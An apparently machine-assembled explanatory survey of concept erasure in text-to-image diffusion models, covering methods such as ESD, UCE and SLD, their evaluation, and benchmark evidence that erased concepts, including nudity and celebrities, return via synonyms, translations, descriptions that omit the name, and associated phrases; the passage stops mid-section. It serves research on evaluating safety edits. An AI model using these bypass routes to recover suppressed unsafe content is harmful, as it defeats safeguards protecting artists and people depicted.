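# Why robust concept unlearning in generative models is hard, and the evidence that erased concepts can return

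## What is concept erasure, and how is it usually judged?

Concept erasure, also called concept unlearning, means changing a trained generative model, or its sampling procedure, so that it stops producing a chosen concept. The concept can be an object (such as a church), a particular person, a painter's style, or a kind of content such as nudity. The model's other outputs should stay the same. Most of the research is on text-to-image models, and much of it is on Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download.

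The demand for concept erasure comes from how developers train these models. Stable Diffusion learned from subsets of LAION-5B, which contains billions of captioned images scraped from the web. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues report in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) that the model's developers kept the images that the dataset's creators had flagged as possibly inappropriate. The trained model sometimes draws nudity for prompts that never mention it, and it imitates living artists well enough that several have sued. Early releases included a filter that withholds unsafe images, but anyone with the code can switch it off. Concept erasure edits the model's weights instead, in the hope that this will be harder to undo.

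### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in steps. During training, developers take an image, add Gaussian noise of a randomly chosen strength, and train a neural network to predict the noise they added. If $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $c$ the caption and $\theta$ the network's weights, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2,$$

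the average squared error between the true noise $\epsilon$ and the prediction. Generation runs the other way. It begins from the starting noise $z_T$, an array of random numbers with no picture in it. The network predicts the noise, the sampler subtracts some of it, and this repeats (50 steps is a common choice) until a clean image remains. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture.

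*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller array, the latent. All the denoising happens on latents, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. The noise predictor is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input in stages and then expands it again. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, called embeddings, one for each token (a word or part of a word).

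The prompt influences the U-Net through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y).$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the features of the half-finished image, $\tau(y)$ is the embeddings of the prompt $y$, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each image location has a query, and each token has a key and a value. The better a location's query matches a token's key, the more that token's value contributes to the location's output, so "dog" shapes one part of the image and "grass" another. The text enters each layer only through $W_K$ and $W_V$, so they are an obvious place to intervene.

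One more ingredient matters for erasure. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without its conditioning input by discarding that input at random for some training examples. For a text-to-image model the conditioning input is the prompt, so the sampler can request two noise predictions at every step and extrapolate from one through the other:

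$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the change that the prompt makes to the prediction. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. With a larger $\alpha$, the image follows the prompt more closely, but the images are somewhat less varied. The textbook-style *Generative Models* (2026) also describes this trade-off. Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight $w$, where $\alpha = 1 + w$. Several erasure methods reverse the sign of the bracketed term.

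### Three ways to erase

**Fine-tuning: ESD.** Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, builds reversed guidance into the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start from the distribution they would like the erased model to have:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

The original weights are $\theta^*$, the target concept is $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength. The more an image looks like $c$ to the original model, the less likely it becomes. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c\mid x)$ with $P(x\mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm, and using the fact that a diffusion model's noise predictions stand in for such gradients, gives the fine-tuning target:

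$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big].$$

Given the target prompt, the edited model should output the original model's unconditional prediction minus a multiple of the difference the prompt made to the original model's prediction.

Training uses two copies of the model and no training images. The copy being trained generates a partly denoised image for the target prompt. The frozen original predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the formula combines the two predictions into a target. One gradient step then moves the first copy's prediction towards that target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps per concept. A simpler objective, which *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) describes as widely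 used, trains the model to make the same prediction for the target prompt as for a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty string. ESD with $\eta = 0$ would amount to the empty-string version, and a positive $\eta$ moves the prediction past neutral, further from the erased concept.

The choice of which weights to tune matters as much as the formula. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, and its effect is mostly limited to prompts that name the target. ESD-u tunes everything in the U-Net except those layers. The ESD team made heat maps of the network generating a car and found that cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt contained the word, while self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another, contributed either way. The team therefore recommends ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when no word in the prompt suggests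 it.

**Closed-form editing: UCE.** A partly overlapping team dispensed with training altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, observe that $W_K$ and $W_V$ are linear maps applied to text embeddings, so one can solve for new matrices directly. Let $E$ be the set of embeddings to edit, $P$ the set to preserve and $W_0$ the old matrix, and let $r_e$ be the embedding of the concept that is to replace $e$. For each of the two matrices, UCE minimises

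$$\sum_{e\in E}\big\|We - W_0r_e\big\|^2+\sum_{p\in P}\big\|(W-W_0)\,p\big\|^2 .$$

The erase term sends each target embedding $e$ to $W_0r_e$, the output that the old matrix gave for the replacement. For an artist's name the replacement might be "art", and for nudity the team used the empty prompt. The preserve term penalises any change in the outputs for retained concepts. Because the whole expression is quadratic in $W$, setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum in one go:

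$$W=W_0\Big(\sum_{e\in E}r_e\,e^{T}+\sum_{p\in P}p\,p^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{e\in E}e\,e^{T}+\sum_{p\in P}p\,p^{T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The edit takes less than a minute. It is a least-squares compromise, so when a target and a retained concept have similar embeddings, neither is mapped exactly to its intended output. For this reason, *SPEED* (2025), a later closed-form method, treats the two sums as an erasure error and a preservation error. UCE changes only a small part of the network, and the self-attention and convolutional layers, which produce much of the image, keep their original weights. Later work still uses UCE as a baseline, including *PIU* (2026), a study of erasing facial identities, which adapts it.

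**Steering at inference time.** The remaining approach changes the sampling process but not the model's weights. Its simplest form is the negative prompt. In the notation of *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025), the sampler uses $\hat\epsilon^+ + \phi(\hat\epsilon^+ - \hat\epsilon^-)$, where $\hat\epsilon^+$ is the prediction for what the user wants and $\hat\epsilon^-$ is the prediction for what they want to avoid. Each step therefore moves away from the unwanted description.

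Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD, is more selective. It needs three predictions per step: one with no prompt, one with the user's prompt $c_p$, and one with a text $c_S$ that describes the unwanted content. The default text lists twenty terms, from "hate" to "cruelty". The sampler then uses

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)-\gamma\big],\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big].$$

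Without $\gamma$, this is ordinary guidance with scale $s_g$. The factor $\mu$ has a separate value for each element of the latent. It is zero unless a threshold test indicates that the user's prompt is pulling that element towards the unwanted content, in which case it grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a cap of 1. Schramowski and colleagues also add a warm-up period and a momentum term. During warm-up, the first steps run without the correction so that the picture keeps its overall composition. The momentum term strengthens the correction along directions where it persists.

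SLD leaves the model's knowledge intact, and it works only because the model can still predict what the unwanted content would look like. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave out SLD's correction.

Later methods mostly combine or harden these ideas. Some add parts to the network instead of editing existing weights: *Receler* (2023) places a small trainable eraser after each cross-attention layer. Five others come up often in the experiments on recovery:

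- MACE (2024) combines a closed-form edit of cross-attention with small add-on modules, one per concept, and merges them so that it can erase up to 100 concepts.
- SalUn (2023) uses gradients to pick out the weights that matter most for the target and updates only those.
- AdvUnlearn (2024) alternates between finding prompts that bring the target back and training against them, a nested ("bilevel") optimisation with an extra loss for retained concepts, as Xie, Liu and Zhang explain in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025).
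- RECE, from *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), starts with a UCE edit, derives new embeddings that still evoke the concept, erases those too, and repeats.
- STEREO searches for adversarial prompts in one stage and fine-tunes the model against them in another.

### Erasing a concept and forgetting training data

"Unlearning" also has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with concept erasure. In classical machine unlearning, someone asks a developer to remove particular training examples, perhaps because they contain personal data. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if the developer had trained it without those examples. Formally, the unlearning procedure should produce models with nearly the same distribution as models retrained on the remaining data.

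Concept erasure has no list of training examples to remove. A model learns what nudity or a Van Gogh painting looks like from a large and unknown part of its training set, including pictures whose captions mention neither. Removing one photograph's influence would barely change a concept that thousands of others support. A model could also stop drawing a concept on request while its weights still carry traces of every relevant training image.

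The natural reference point is a model retrained from scratch on data with every image of the target removed, since this is the best available example of a model that never learned it. But retraining takes a lot of computation. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0, on data filtered to remove explicit images, at 150,000 GPU-hours. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that repeating such a run each time an artist asks for removal is impractical.

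Training on filtered data is also an imperfect reference. On 4,703 test prompts, the ESD team found 796 images with exposed body parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. The filter presumably missed some pictures, but training is too expensive to repeat with variations to isolate the cause. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that closeness to a retrained model is neither necessary nor sufficient for unlearning in generative models, because what matters is the output, and information about the target can survive through related concepts and paraphrases.

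### The usual test

In practice researchers judge erasure by looking at pictures, or by having a classifier look at them. The object test from the ESD paper is typical. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues took ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and made ten ESD-u models, each with one class erased. They generated 500 images per class with the prompt "an image of a" followed by the class name, and counted how often a pretrained classifier, ResNet-50, gave that class as its top answer. The UCE team repeated the test on the same classes, without using any preserve terms. Some of the results, in per cent:

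| Erased class | Target: unedited | Target: ESD-u | Target: UCE | Other nine: unedited | Other nine: ESD-u | Other nine: UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 15.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 85.1 | 64.5 | 90.3 |
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 8.4 | 78.7 | 71.6 | 80.2 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 | 77.4 | 51.5 | 78.7 |
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 49.4 | 77.0 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 79.8 |

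On these numbers, UCE does best on both measures, nearly eliminating the target without lowering scores on the other classes. But the classifier recognised only 15.6% of the unedited model's cassette players, so reducing that score to zero is a small achievement. UCE models also scored slightly higher than the unedited model on the other nine classes. There is no obvious reason why deleting one object should improve the rest, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

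A falling score can also overstate the erasure. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues inspected their failures, they found churches without crosses and parachutes without ribs. A classifier that relies on such details may not recognize a parachute that most people still would, and the image would then be counted as a successful erasure.

The standard test for nudity erasure uses I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues took from real users' requests. Many of these prompts never mention anything explicit, so I2P is a somewhat harder test than naming the target. Researchers run a nudity detector called NudeNet over the generated images and report the drop in detections. The ESD team found that ESD-u cut the number of flagged images from 796 to 134, or 83%. The UCE team used the same prompts and detector but reports a 64% reduction for ESD-u. Different detector settings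 or counting rules could explain the gap, so percentages from different papers are only loosely comparable.

Some teams ask people to judge whether an artistic style has been erased. In the ESD study, 13 participants saw five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another image was by the same artist. Real works scored 3.85 on average, and the unedited model's imitations scored 3.21. The imitations' score fell to 1.12 with ESD-x, 2.00 with SLD and 2.22 with a negative prompt.

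The other half of the test checks that the model still works. Researchers generate images for captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, then compute FID and the CLIP score. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, according to a separate model trained to pair pictures with captions. Models usually still score well after erasure. After UCE erased nudity, for example, the CLIP score fell only from 31.32 to 31.26.

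However, a COCO score averages over everyday captions and gives no special weight to concepts close to the target, so it can hide damage to them. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* reports that erasing "nudity" with the neutral-prompt objective also degrades images of "woman" and "person".

### Three claims that the test can confuse

Suppose an erased model passes. Someone could take the result to mean any of these:

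1. The model does not produce the target when asked for it.
2. Nobody can make the model produce the target.
3. The model no longer contains what it would need to produce the target.

The usual test provides evidence for the opening claim, within the limits of its prompts and classifier, but it reveals very little about the other two. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) explain the gap using a string of nonsense letters, which an ordinary diffusion model still turns into a coherent picture. If an erased model responds to "image of a dog" with a dogless landscape, it might have lost its ability to draw dogs. Or it might still have that ability but treat the word "dog" like the nonsense string. The pictures look the same in both cases. Lu and colleagues call the first possibility destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance.

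Researchers have not always distinguished between these claims. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues write in their abstract that their method removes concepts permanently and "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". This is a claim that nobody can bring the concept back. Their experiments used class names, artists' names and the I2P prompts, and none involved a determined attempt to recover the concept.

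Feng and colleagues give a notation that makes the difference exact. Let $Q$ be the erased model, $\Pi_T$ the distribution of standard prompts for the target, and $h_T(x,y)$ a score between 0 and 1 for whether output $y$ to prompt $x$ shows the target. For any distribution of prompts $\Pi$, the risk is the average score:

$$r(\Pi)=\text{average of } h_T(x,y) \text{ over prompts } x \text{ from } \Pi \text{ and outputs } y \text{ from } Q.$$

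The ordinary risk is $r(\Pi_T)$. The robust risk is the worst case over a set $\mathfrak{Q}_T$ of altered prompt distributions:

$$\sup_{\Pi\in\mathfrak{Q}_T} r(\Pi).$$

Counting dogs in images generated from the prompt "an image of a dog" estimates the ordinary risk. No finite number of failed attempts to recover the concept can show that the worst-case risk is low, because each attempt gives only a lower bound, and a later search may find a better attack. The set $\mathfrak{Q}_T$ also covers only changes to the input, whereas a person who holds the weights can choose the starting noise or train the model further. Neither formula measures what the weights still contain, and any evidence about that has to be indirect.

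The usual test is also a poor way to compare methods. Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to ten objects and three art styles, then used a classifier to check images generated from plain prompts. Every method passed, with the target appearing in 0% to 4.4% of images. ESD-u did better than UCE (1.0% versus 4.4%), the reverse of their order in the ten-class test above. The seven methods differed clearly, however, when the team searched for other inputs that might bring the concepts back.

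## Do erased concepts return when a prompt describes a whole scene?

An ordinary user may bring an erased concept back by accident, without searching for a way to do it. People describe whole scenes, use nicknames, write in their own language, or describe a thing whose name escapes them. A prompt of this kind might get past an erasure in four ways. It can

- name the target among many other things,
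- use a synonym or another language,
- describe the target without naming it, or
- ask for something so closely tied to the target that the model draws both.

In the experiments so far, leaving out the name does the most damage. Extra detail around the name has a more mixed record.

### The target by name, in a busier picture

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is one of the largest tests with ordinary language. It covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters such as Mario and Pikachu, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). For each concept, a language model listed 15 attributes, such as attire, posture or surroundings, then wrote prompts using random combinations of up to three of them. One prompt was "Pikachu dressed in a medieval knight's armor, holding a sword". Each concept has about 10,000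 of these scene prompts, and translations and adversarial prompts bring the total per concept to 16,000.

The prompts for people, characters and styles generally name the target. Those for unsafe content describe a scene, often without any obvious keyword.

The team applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Five of them are SLD, ESD, UCE, Receler and MACE. The others are AC, the method of Kumari and colleagues, which trains the model to treat the target prompt like a prompt for some related concept, and Selective Amnesia (SA), which borrows from research on continual learning. The table gives the recovery rate, meaning the share of images in which a classifier found the target, in per cent:

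| Method | Celebrities | Styles | Characters | Unsafe content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 62.8 | 63.8 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| SLD | 1.2 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 22.8 |
| AC | 2.2 | 41.3 | 33.0 | 43.8 | 30.1 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 34.3 | 14.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 36.3 | 3.4 | 60.3 | 25.0 |
| SA | 0.2 | 19.9 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 17.3 |
| Receler | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 27.2 | 8.6 |
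| MACE | 0.2 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 34.4 | 14.8 |

Celebrities stay erased even in elaborate scenes, but unsafe content still appears in more than a quarter of images with the best method, and UCE hardly changes the rate. Moon and colleagues suspect that this is because a wide range of words is associated with unsafe content. That fits how UCE works, since it changes the model's response to a chosen set of text embeddings, and a prompt can describe a street fight without using any of them.

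The problem looks smaller on I2P, the standard set of prompts for unsafe content. The unedited model produced unsafe images for 33.9% of I2P prompts, about half its rate on the new prompts. Receler's rate was 17.3% on I2P, compared with 27.2% on the new prompts. UCE's rate on I2P was 35.6%, slightly above the unedited model's.

The small numbers in the table are uncertain because the detector sometimes reports a target that isn't there. No ready-made classifier existed for the styles and characters, so Moon and colleagues showed a vision-language model three pictures from the unedited model and asked whether a fourth contained the same target. They tested this detector on labelled pictures of Disney characters and of art movements such as Impressionism. It caught about 83% of true cases in both sets, with false alarms on 1.5% of the character pictures and 4.7% of the style pictures. Receler's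 2.6% and 3.8% could therefore consist largely of false alarms, but AC's 41.3% is too high for that.

Recovery is only part of the benchmark, which looks at each method from six perspectives. These are the best and worst methods on each measure, averaged over the categories:

| Perspective | What the team measured | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Recovery rate on scene prompts | Receler | AC |
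| Faithfulness | Image quality for unrelated prompts | UCE | SA |
| Faithfulness | Image quality for target prompts | UCE | SA |
| Alignment | Match to unrelated captions | UCE | MACE |
| Alignment | Presence of everything in the prompt except the target | AC | Receler |
| Pinpoint-ness | Survival of concepts close to the target | UCE | SA |
| Multilingual robustness | Recovery rate on translated prompts | Receler | AC |
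| Attack robustness | Recovery rate on adversarial prompts | Receler | AC |
| Efficiency | Computing time | SLD | SA |

UCE has the best average rank across the nine measures, 2.8, although it ranks sixth out of seven at keeping the target out of scenes. Six of the measures assess something other than removal, so the average favours methods that change the model little. The average is therefore a poor guide for an operator who mainly wants the target removed.

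Receler came last on one of the alignment measures. For this measure, Moon and colleagues listed the physical things in each prompt other than the target and used a vision-language model to check whether each one appeared in the image. Receler's images contained 49.7% of them, against 56.4% for the unedited model and 60.1% for AC. This may explain some of Receler's success, because a model that leaves out more of every scene will probably leave out the target more often too, even if it hasn't lost any particular ability to draw it.

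Every prompt in this benchmark is fairly rich, so the results do not show how much the richness itself matters. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an answer because it grades its evaluation prompts by complexity. Its main aim is to promote Diversified Unlearning, a training procedure that erases a concept through a varied set of prompts instead of a single keyword. The evaluation prompts for objects have five levels: the bare name ("Image of Cassette Player"), the object in a setting, a close-up, a mid-range view and a long-range view.

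They ran the usual keyword-based versions of five methods: ESD, UCE, AP (the adversarial preservation method mentioned earlier), and the more recent AGE and ACE. When a method had erased only the cassette player, the results were close to perfect. Across all levels, ResNet-50's top five predictions included a cassette player for at most 1.2% of images, compared with 93.2% for the unedited model. Garbage trucks were a little harder to erase. Four methods stayed between 0.2% and 12.6%, and AGE reached 41.6%. Pham and colleagues remark that single-object erasure leaves "little room for improvement". So when only one object has been erased and the prompt still names it, adding a detailed setting usually does not bring it back.

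Erasing five objects at once gave a different picture. (Why several targets are harder than one is a separate problem.) Here is how often one of the erased objects appeared among the classifier's top five guesses, in per cent:

| Prompt level | UCE | ESD | AP | AGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare name | 13.6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 18.6 |
| In a setting | 14.0 | 35.6 | 23.8 | 42.8 |
| Close-up | 12.2 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 31.8 |
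| Mid-range view | 10.0 | 30.2 | 24.6 | 44.4 |
| Long-range view | 6.6 | 27.8 | 21.4 | 39.8 |

ESD, AP and AGE all erase less well as soon as the prompt includes any setting, and adding more complexity after that makes no consistent difference. These three methods fine-tune the model on prompts much like the bare name, so their erasure seems tied more to that phrase than to the object. UCE shows no such jump. Its figures decline slowly down the column, which could be a real effect, or ResNet-50 could be missing small, distant objects. Figures for the unedited model would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the graded results don't include them.

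The same team saw a similar pattern after erasing ten celebrities together. ESD, AP and AGE did best on prompts with little more than a celebrity's name and noticeably worse on longer ones.

### Synonyms and other languages

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tests whether models still generate an erased concept when the prompt doesn't name it. The benchmark covers 206 concepts across everyday objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and brand logos. For each concept, ChatGPT wrote up to ten synonyms, as well as five short and five long descriptions that avoid its name. The team generated 30 images per prompt and used a classifier to check whether the concept appeared.

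The clearest results are for the 79 objects. Wei and colleagues report the share of images without the target. Turned round into recovery rates, in per cent, their figures are:

| Method | Name | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 94.3 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |
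| AC | 83.5 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 78.8 |

AC hardly erased objects, so its row is not evidence about synonyms. Forget-Me-Not, another method in the study, also hardly erased them on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

For the other three, synonyms weaken the erasure more than the raw numbers suggest, because even the unedited model drew the right object for only 59.1% of the synonyms, perhaps because some of ChatGPT's synonyms are obscure. With MACE, the object's name produces it at about 1.5% of the unedited model's rate, and a synonym does so at 16%. For ESD, the figures are 11% and 30%. These are still successful erasures by most standards, but a synonym such as "kitten" is clearly more likely to produce a cat than the word "cat" is.

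Moon and colleagues translated 1,000 prompts per concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, and every method had a lower average recovery rate on the translations than on the English scene prompts. This is partly because the unedited model also produced the concepts less often, at 48.9% instead of 64.9%. But even relative to the unedited model, most methods suppressed the concepts at least as well as in English. Receler's recovery rate fell from 13% of the unedited model's rate to 6%, while MACE's stayed roughly level, at 23% in English and 25% in translation.

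There are two exceptions. AC's recovery rate for celebrities rose from 2.2% in English to 12.8% in translation. A celebrity's name is normally the same in all these languages, so the words around the name must have caused the increase. After MACE had erased unsafe content, the model still produced it for 35.4% of translated prompts, slightly more than the unedited model's 32.2%. All five languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, so the experiment provides little evidence about Hindi or Chinese.

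### Descriptions that leave out the name

One of the prompts for an erased dog in the EMMA benchmark begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". Stable Diffusion usually generates the right object from a description like this, and it often still does after erasure. With MACE, the erased object appears in only 1.4% of images when the prompt names it, but in 29.5% when the prompt is a long description. With ESD, long descriptions produce the object half as often as they do in the unedited model.

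Wei and colleagues checked that the descriptions were fair by having four native English speakers read a sample and choose the concept from five options, two of which were visually similar to it. They chose correctly every time for objects, 80% of the time for styles, and more than 90% of the time overall. Choosing from a list is easier than naming the concept without one, but the object descriptions seem to identify their objects.

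The other groups show why an erased model's score must be compared with the unedited model's. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the right celebrity for only 4.0% of short descriptions and 7.5% of long ones. The benchmark therefore gives it an "erasing ability" of 96.0% and 92.5%, although nothing was erased from it. A similar score for an erased model is not evidence that the erasure worked, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

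Logos are a less extreme case. When the prompt named the brand, MACE cut the recovery rate from 42.7% to 10.2%. With a long description, it cut the rate only from 15.8% to 10.5%. For unsafe content, the drop on long descriptions was smaller still, from 39.4% to 34.5%. Although the two final logo rates are similar, the edit removed about three quarters of the named logos but only a third of the described ones. A constant rate of false alarms could produce some of this pattern, because it would matter most where the true rates are low.

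The object classifier seems less reliable on images from edited models than on images from the unedited model. EMMA chose it from three candidates by comparing the objects each one listed with those the team had listed for a sample of images. The agreement score is the number of objects on both lists divided by the number on either list, so 1 means identical lists. The chosen classifier scored 0.970 on images from the unedited model, but 0.681, 0.653 and 0.698 on images from models edited with MACE, UCE and ESD, respectively.

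This large drop has more than one possible cause. The unedited model's pictures came from prompts that named the object, while the edited models' pictures also came from descriptions, which tend to produce busier scenes. The score also covers every object in a picture, so a disagreement may concern a background chair rather than the target. Moon and colleagues argue that automatic detection captures relative differences between methods even when the absolute numbers are off. The similar agreement scores of the three edited models give this argument some support. It is weaker when comparing an edited model with the original, or a prompt that only names the object with a paragraph-long description, because the detector's errors may also differ between the two sets of pictures.

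The most dramatic effect of leaving out a name comes from the graded prompts of Pham and colleagues, this time for Mario. A vision-language model compared each image with a reference picture and rated the resemblance from 0 to 4. The table shows the average rating on a scale of 0 to 100, so it measures likeness and not the share of images that contain Mario:

| Prompt | UCE | ESD | AP | AGE | ACE |
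|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario's name | 9.6 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Mario doing something | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Mario acting on an object | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Mario with another character | 17.3 | 17.9 | 15.1 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Description without his name | 77.3 | 48.5 | 38.1 | 15.4 | 1.4 |

For four of the five methods, adding an action to the name either makes Mario less recognisable or leaves his recognisability at zero. Dropping the name makes him much more recognisable for UCE, ESD and AP. If prompt complexity alone were responsible, recognisability should have risen steadily through the intermediate levels.

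However, the prompt describes Mario in detail even without his name. It asks for a short, stocky Italian plumber with a red hat, a thick moustache, blue overalls and white gloves, and it mentions both Nintendo and the Mushroom Kingdom. Any model that follows it will draw somebody who looks like Mario. The rating instructions count silhouette and colours as well as the face, so even a model that had never seen Mario might score well above zero. The comparison includes neither the unedited model nor a model trained without Mario, so we cannot tell how much of UCE's score of 77.3 comes from retained knowledge of Mario and how much comes from following the description.

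ACE's score of 1.4 is hard to interpret for the same reason. ACE may have removed Mario thoroughly, or stopped the model from drawing moustached plumbers in general. The team tested whether the model could still draw ten other characters, from Batman to Sonic, but didn't test ordinary plumbers.

Diversified Unlearning did not solve this problem, although it was designed to represent the concept more richly. Adding it to ESD reduced the likeness to Mario from 17.9 to 6.0 when he shared the scene with another character, but raised it from 48.5 to 59.1 when the prompt left out his name. On the prompt without his name, the likeness also rose for UCE, from 77.3 to 84.6, but fell slightly for AP, from 38.1 to 33.8. The training prompts vary the context but keep the keyword (for example, "Mario" plus some activity), which may be why they teach the model more about the word than about the character.

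### Related concepts that carry the target with them

A prompt can also bring back an erased concept that it neither names nor describes. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, tested a version of Stable Diffusion from which SPM (Semi-Permeable Membrane), a method that adds small adapters to the network, had erased "Van Gogh style". Given the prompt "A painting of starry night", which mentions no artist and doesn't hint at brushwork, the model still painted the scene in Van Gogh's style.

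Fuchi and Takagi attribute this to "starry night" and Van Gogh's style occurring together in the training data. Captions for reproductions of *The Starry Night* include the painting's title, often alongside the artist's name, so the model probably learned to associate both with the same swirling sky. Erasure then targeted only the artist's name. If the edit leaves the cross-attention keys and values for "starry" and "night" mostly unchanged, those words will still evoke the style without the artist's name.

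The evidence is a single picture, with no recovery rate. Because *The Starry Night* is one of the most reproduced paintings, the model may have recalled that particular canvas, which would show little about whether it can still paint other subjects, such as a railway station, in Van Gogh's style. A better prompt would keep the association with Van Gogh but move away from the painting's title. The same paper suggests one about a lone oak and a "swirling starry night", although "swirling" comes close to describing the style.

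Associations like this are common. When asked for a musician in front of "a landmark of Paris", the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the Eiffel Tower in one picture and the Arc de Triomphe in another. Fuchi and Takagi also cite an earlier benchmark, Six-CD, in which a prompt for a model in an oil painting produced a nude about 13% of the time. Association may also explain why, in the Mario experiment, his likeness rose when the prompt included a second character, such as Princess Peach, who rarely appears without him. But those prompts also contain his name, so the second character may not be the cause.

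To test for such associations systematically, Fuchi and Takagi have a language model write prompts that are related to the target but don't name it, and they keep only those that make the unedited model produce the target. This avoids the problem with EMMA's celebrities, because a prompt that never worked cannot count as a success for erasure. They count an image as a failure only if an image caption and a separate detection model both identify the target, which should reduce false alarms but miss some real failures. They tested 11 methods on 18 concepts and found many of the erased models vulnerable to these prompts when the target was an object.

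The test is harsher than everyday use because it concentrates on phrases already known to work. It shows that simple phrases can bring the concept back, but not how often an ordinary user would write one. Developers could also erase "starry night" to stop it from bringing back Van Gogh, but that might damage ordinary night skies. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports that Receler and MACE frequently produce images unrelated to the prompt when the prompt describes something close to an erased concept.

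## What happens when many concepts, or a combination, must be erased?

An operator who has to remove one artist's style will probably have to remove others too, and the requests may arrive over months. Most erasure methods began as tools for a single target. With many targets, erased concepts may still appear, or concepts that should have stayed may disappear. Most of the larger experiments show more of the second problem.

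Erasing several concepts can be less reliable than erasing one, even if the edits don't interfere with each other. Suppose a model suppresses each of five targets 95% of the time and, for illustration, that these successes are independent. When a prompt names all five, the probability that the image contains none of them is $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, so nearly a quarter of the images contain at least one target. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and the share of clean images could range from 75% if failures never coincided to 95% if they always did.

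That calculation doesn't explain why ESD did much worse in Pham and colleagues' study after erasing five objects than after erasing one, because each prompt dealt with only one object. Some of the five objects may be harder to erase, and the edits may also have interfered with one another.

### How one edit disturbs another

All the targets share the same weights. In UCE, a single matrix $W$ must handle every target and every retained concept. A text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, so $W$ can map at most 768 linearly independent embeddings to exactly the outputs the operator chooses. Edits start to affect other concepts well before that limit, because text embeddings have a large component in common (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *No Concept Escapes the Audit*). An edit that changes the output along this component changes it for nearly every prompt.

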